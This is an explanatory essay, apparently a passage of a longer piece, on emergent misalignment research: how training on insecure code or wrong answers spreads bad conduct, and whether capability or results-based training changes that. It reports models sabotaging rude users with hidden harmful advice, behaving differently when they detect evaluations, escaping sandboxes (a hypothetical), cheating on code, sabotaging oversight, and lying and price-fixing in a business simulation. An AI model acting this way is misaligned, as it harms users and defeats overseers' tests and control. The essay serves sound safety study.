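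So harmful training does not seem to replace the Assistant with a character who is equally bad everywhere. The model might instead acquire a bad character that appears mainly in situations like those in training, as some people are honest with friends but dishonest at work. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers another possibility, that the training damages the model's ability to keep characters distinct.

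The result of the educational comparison, which gives the character explanation much of its support, also did not replicate in a smaller model. In Nadaf's experiments, 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of answers were misaligned after training on insecure code, and 4.5 to 8.0 per cent after training on the educational version. Either the smaller model did not detect the difference in intention, or the effect was too weak to measure properly.

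### The effect in larger models

In the largest replication attempt, Schreiber and Goldstein trained GPT-4o and 12 open models separately on secure and insecure code, then asked them to complete 240 neutral sentences. Given a sentence that began with a friend's betrayal, DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote about ending the friendship after training on secure code, but about threatening the friend with a gun and then shooting after training on insecure code.

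GPT-4o became misaligned again, but only two of the 12 open models did so in both training runs, and three more did so in one. The two models affected in both runs each had more than 200 billion *parameters*, the numbers adjusted during training, and larger models tended to show a stronger effect (a correlation of 0.67). The misalignment also tended to appear late in training, so developers could have avoided it by stopping earlier, while keeping on average 93 per cent of what the model had learned about writing insecure code.

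Larger models are usually more capable, so this result is some evidence against the idea that capability protects a model's character. It fits the multiplicative toy model better, because a more capable model may be better at working out what its training implies about the Assistant, whether good or bad. But 13 models are a small sample, and a single rate of misalignment can be misleading. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found that models with similar overall rates could differ markedly in which behaviours had changed. It also notes that a model can appear misaligned because training has made it less competent. For example, a wrong answer to a factual question may be a mistake rather than a lie.

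### Skill and goodness inside the model

At first sight, these experiments suggest that competence and goodness are linked in a language model, since training it to do bad work also made it behave badly in general. The strongest evidence is the mathematics training, because wrong answers to sums seldom hurt anybody, yet training on them led to about as much misalignment as training on bad medical advice.

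But Wang and colleagues produced the wrong answers by telling GPT-4o to get things wrong, so the answers may have looked like deliberate mistakes by someone who knew the right ones. Training on subtle errors, which came with more technical detail, caused slightly more misalignment than training on absurd ones, although models trained on absurd errors also gave more joke answers, which the scoring left out. Betley and colleagues found that equally insecure code caused little misalignment when the examples presented it as educational. The models therefore seem to associate bad character with deceiving or failing a user on purpose, rather than with a lack of skill.

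Researchers could check this by training a model on honest mistakes, written by people who try hard, admit their doubts and still get things wrong. If the model became broadly misaligned, poor work alone would be enough to cause misalignment. Researchers would also need to test the reverse, by training a model with middling conduct to do harder work well and seeing whether its conduct improves. Training GPT-4o on correct answers could not show an improvement, because its misalignment score was already about zero.

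A character can be both skilled and bad. *Story Imprinting* (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one person gives another advice. In 100 of them, the adviser responds to an insult by slipping harmful advice into an otherwise friendly answer. The trained model did the same in 16 per cent of conversations with rude users, and never with polite ones. Fewer than 2 per cent of the stories were enough to teach the model to sabotage users while keeping a helpful, knowledgeable manner.

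The same researchers found that the Assistant picks up habits mainly from characters who resemble it. When helpful and dismissive characters had different odd habits, such as suddenly talking about bees or crows, the model adopted the helpful characters' habit about 50 per cent of the time and the dismissive characters' about 10 per cent. In stories that were otherwise identical, it copied characters from famous universities such as Yale 49.6 per cent of the time and those from less famous ones 21.7 per cent.

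This suggests that the model represents the Assistant as something like a graduate of an elite university, but it does not show that the model associates education with goodness. The model's answers to moral questions moved toward whichever position the elite characters held. When those characters argued for putting future generations first, 54.8 per cent of the answers favoured doing so, compared with 21.1 per cent when they argued for helping people alive today.

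Some evidence suggests that models associate the appearance of expertise with good behaviour. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) found that telling a model to act as an expert made it safer but lowered its scores on a test of knowledge, so playing the role evidently doesn't give a model an expert's knowledge. If safer behaviour comes with the role, developers could make a model more capable without making it better behaved, or the reverse.

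### Do newer models behave better?

Successive releases by the same company would seem to offer the most direct evidence about how capability relates to conduct. In a hypothetical example, a company tests two models in a *sandbox*, a closed environment meant to contain a program's effects. The first model uses files from outside the sandbox in 40 per cent of test scenarios, and its more capable successor does so in 3 per cent.

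That would be a large improvement, but greater intelligence may not be the cause. Developers can also change how they train a model between releases, and a company that sees its model break out of sandboxes has a strong reason to train the next one not to.

The newer model might also recognise the tests. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a Llama model on documents stating that it wrote code in a certain style only during evaluations. The model then used that style when researchers told it about an evaluation or when it could infer one. Suppose that the newer model in the invented example recognises 90 per cent of scenarios as tests and never breaks the rules in those. An overall rate of 3 per cent would then mean that in the scenarios it took to be real, it broke them this often:

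3 ÷ 0.10 = 30 per cent

That is not much better than the older model's 40 per cent. A model could also suspect a test and behave no differently. But the example shows that if suspicion does change behaviour, a low average reveals little.

A real improvement in a model's behavior may be easy to lose. Among the models that Schreiber and Goldstein tested, those that behaved best at first deteriorated most after training on insecure code, even when the analysis adjusted for model size. But those models may have been more sensitive to any further training, so the result doesn't show that good conduct itself is fragile.

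Comparisons of publicly released models may also be biased. If companies hold back models that fail their tests, the released models will tend to combine high capability with good behaviour. This pattern would appear even if capability had no effect on behaviour or made it worse. A fairer comparison would include the models that companies held back and use tests that no model could recognise as tests.

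### Will training for results weaken the inheritance?

If language models learn good conduct by imitating people, the human link between intelligence and good conduct could carry over to them for as long as they draw on human characters. A more capable model would play the Assistant more skilfully, and its conduct would depend on which character its training had selected. But developers increasingly train models on results, such as whether a program runs or a proof is correct, rather than on how closely their answers resemble human writing. The link may weaken as this training grows.

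One reason to expect this is that training for results can produce skill without any human character. As Marks and colleagues point out, programs have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level without seeing any human games. They also imagine a company rewarding a chatbot for keeping users engaged. The model might learn to switch to whichever character each user finds most absorbing, even if none of those characters wanted to keep anyone online. Its overall behaviour would then serve a goal that came from the reward, not from any person in the training text.

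Byrnes, who expects training for results to make powerful agents ruthless, would see this as an early form of the problem. Some experimental evidence already supports that view. Wang and colleagues found that models that had learned to cheat on coding problems showed more deception and more sabotage of oversight, though no broad misalignment. *PerMix-RLVR* (2026) reports that models trained on answers a computer can check respond less to instructions to adopt a persona. This could mean that human characters are losing influence over the models, or equally that the Assistant has become a more stable character, which developers might welcome.

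Character learned from text can also be fragile. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that changing what models read about AI during pretraining affected how well they behaved at first. But even the best-behaved models became misaligned after harmful training.

On the other side, Marks and colleagues argue that training usually reuses what a model already has, just as evolution made wings, flippers and hands from the same bones. If a model can already imitate thousands of purposeful people, there is little reason for training to create a new kind of purpose. They also report that the character explanation did not become noticeably less useful when developers greatly expanded post-training during 2025. This is an impression rather than a measurement, and all three work at Anthropic, but they have watched many models closely.

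The experiment with o3-mini supports them. Wang and colleagues rewarded only wrong answers, yet a rebellious human character appeared in the model's reasoning. The results-based training had worked at least partly through what the model had learned from text. This is only mildly reassuring, because human writing contains bad characters as well as good ones, so a model can become worse and still be humanlike. In a simulation that Marks and colleagues describe, Claude Opus 4.6 was told to run a business for maximum profit. It fixed prices with competitors and lied in negotiations, as an unscrupulous human manager might.

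Developers can also keep retraining a model's character. Suppose that each round of training for results removes 5 per cent of the inherited character's influence, and that a round of character training then restores a tenth of whatever is missing. If h is the share that remains, then after each round:

new h = 0.95h + 0.1 × (1 − 0.95h)

| Rounds of training | Influence left without character training | With character training |
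|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 75% |
| 50 | 8% | 69% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 69% |

With these invented figures, regular character training stops the decline at about 69 per cent. But the calculation assumes that character training works as well in the hundredth round as in the first. Training a model to be honest relies partly on what it has learned from people, such as that honest people admit mistakes and don't mislead by omission. If training for results eroded those associations, each round of honesty training might affect a narrower range of behaviour.

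Developers could measure this by saving copies of a large model at several points during results-based training and repeating the insecure-code experiment on each copy. If the inherited associations survive, training on insecure code should still affect how the model behaves in unrelated conversations, while training on the educational version should not. If the associations fade, both kinds of training should increasingly affect only the model's code. A model without these associations would be harder to corrupt by accident, but good conduct would also spread less readily from one task to another, so developers would have to teach it separately for each kind of work.
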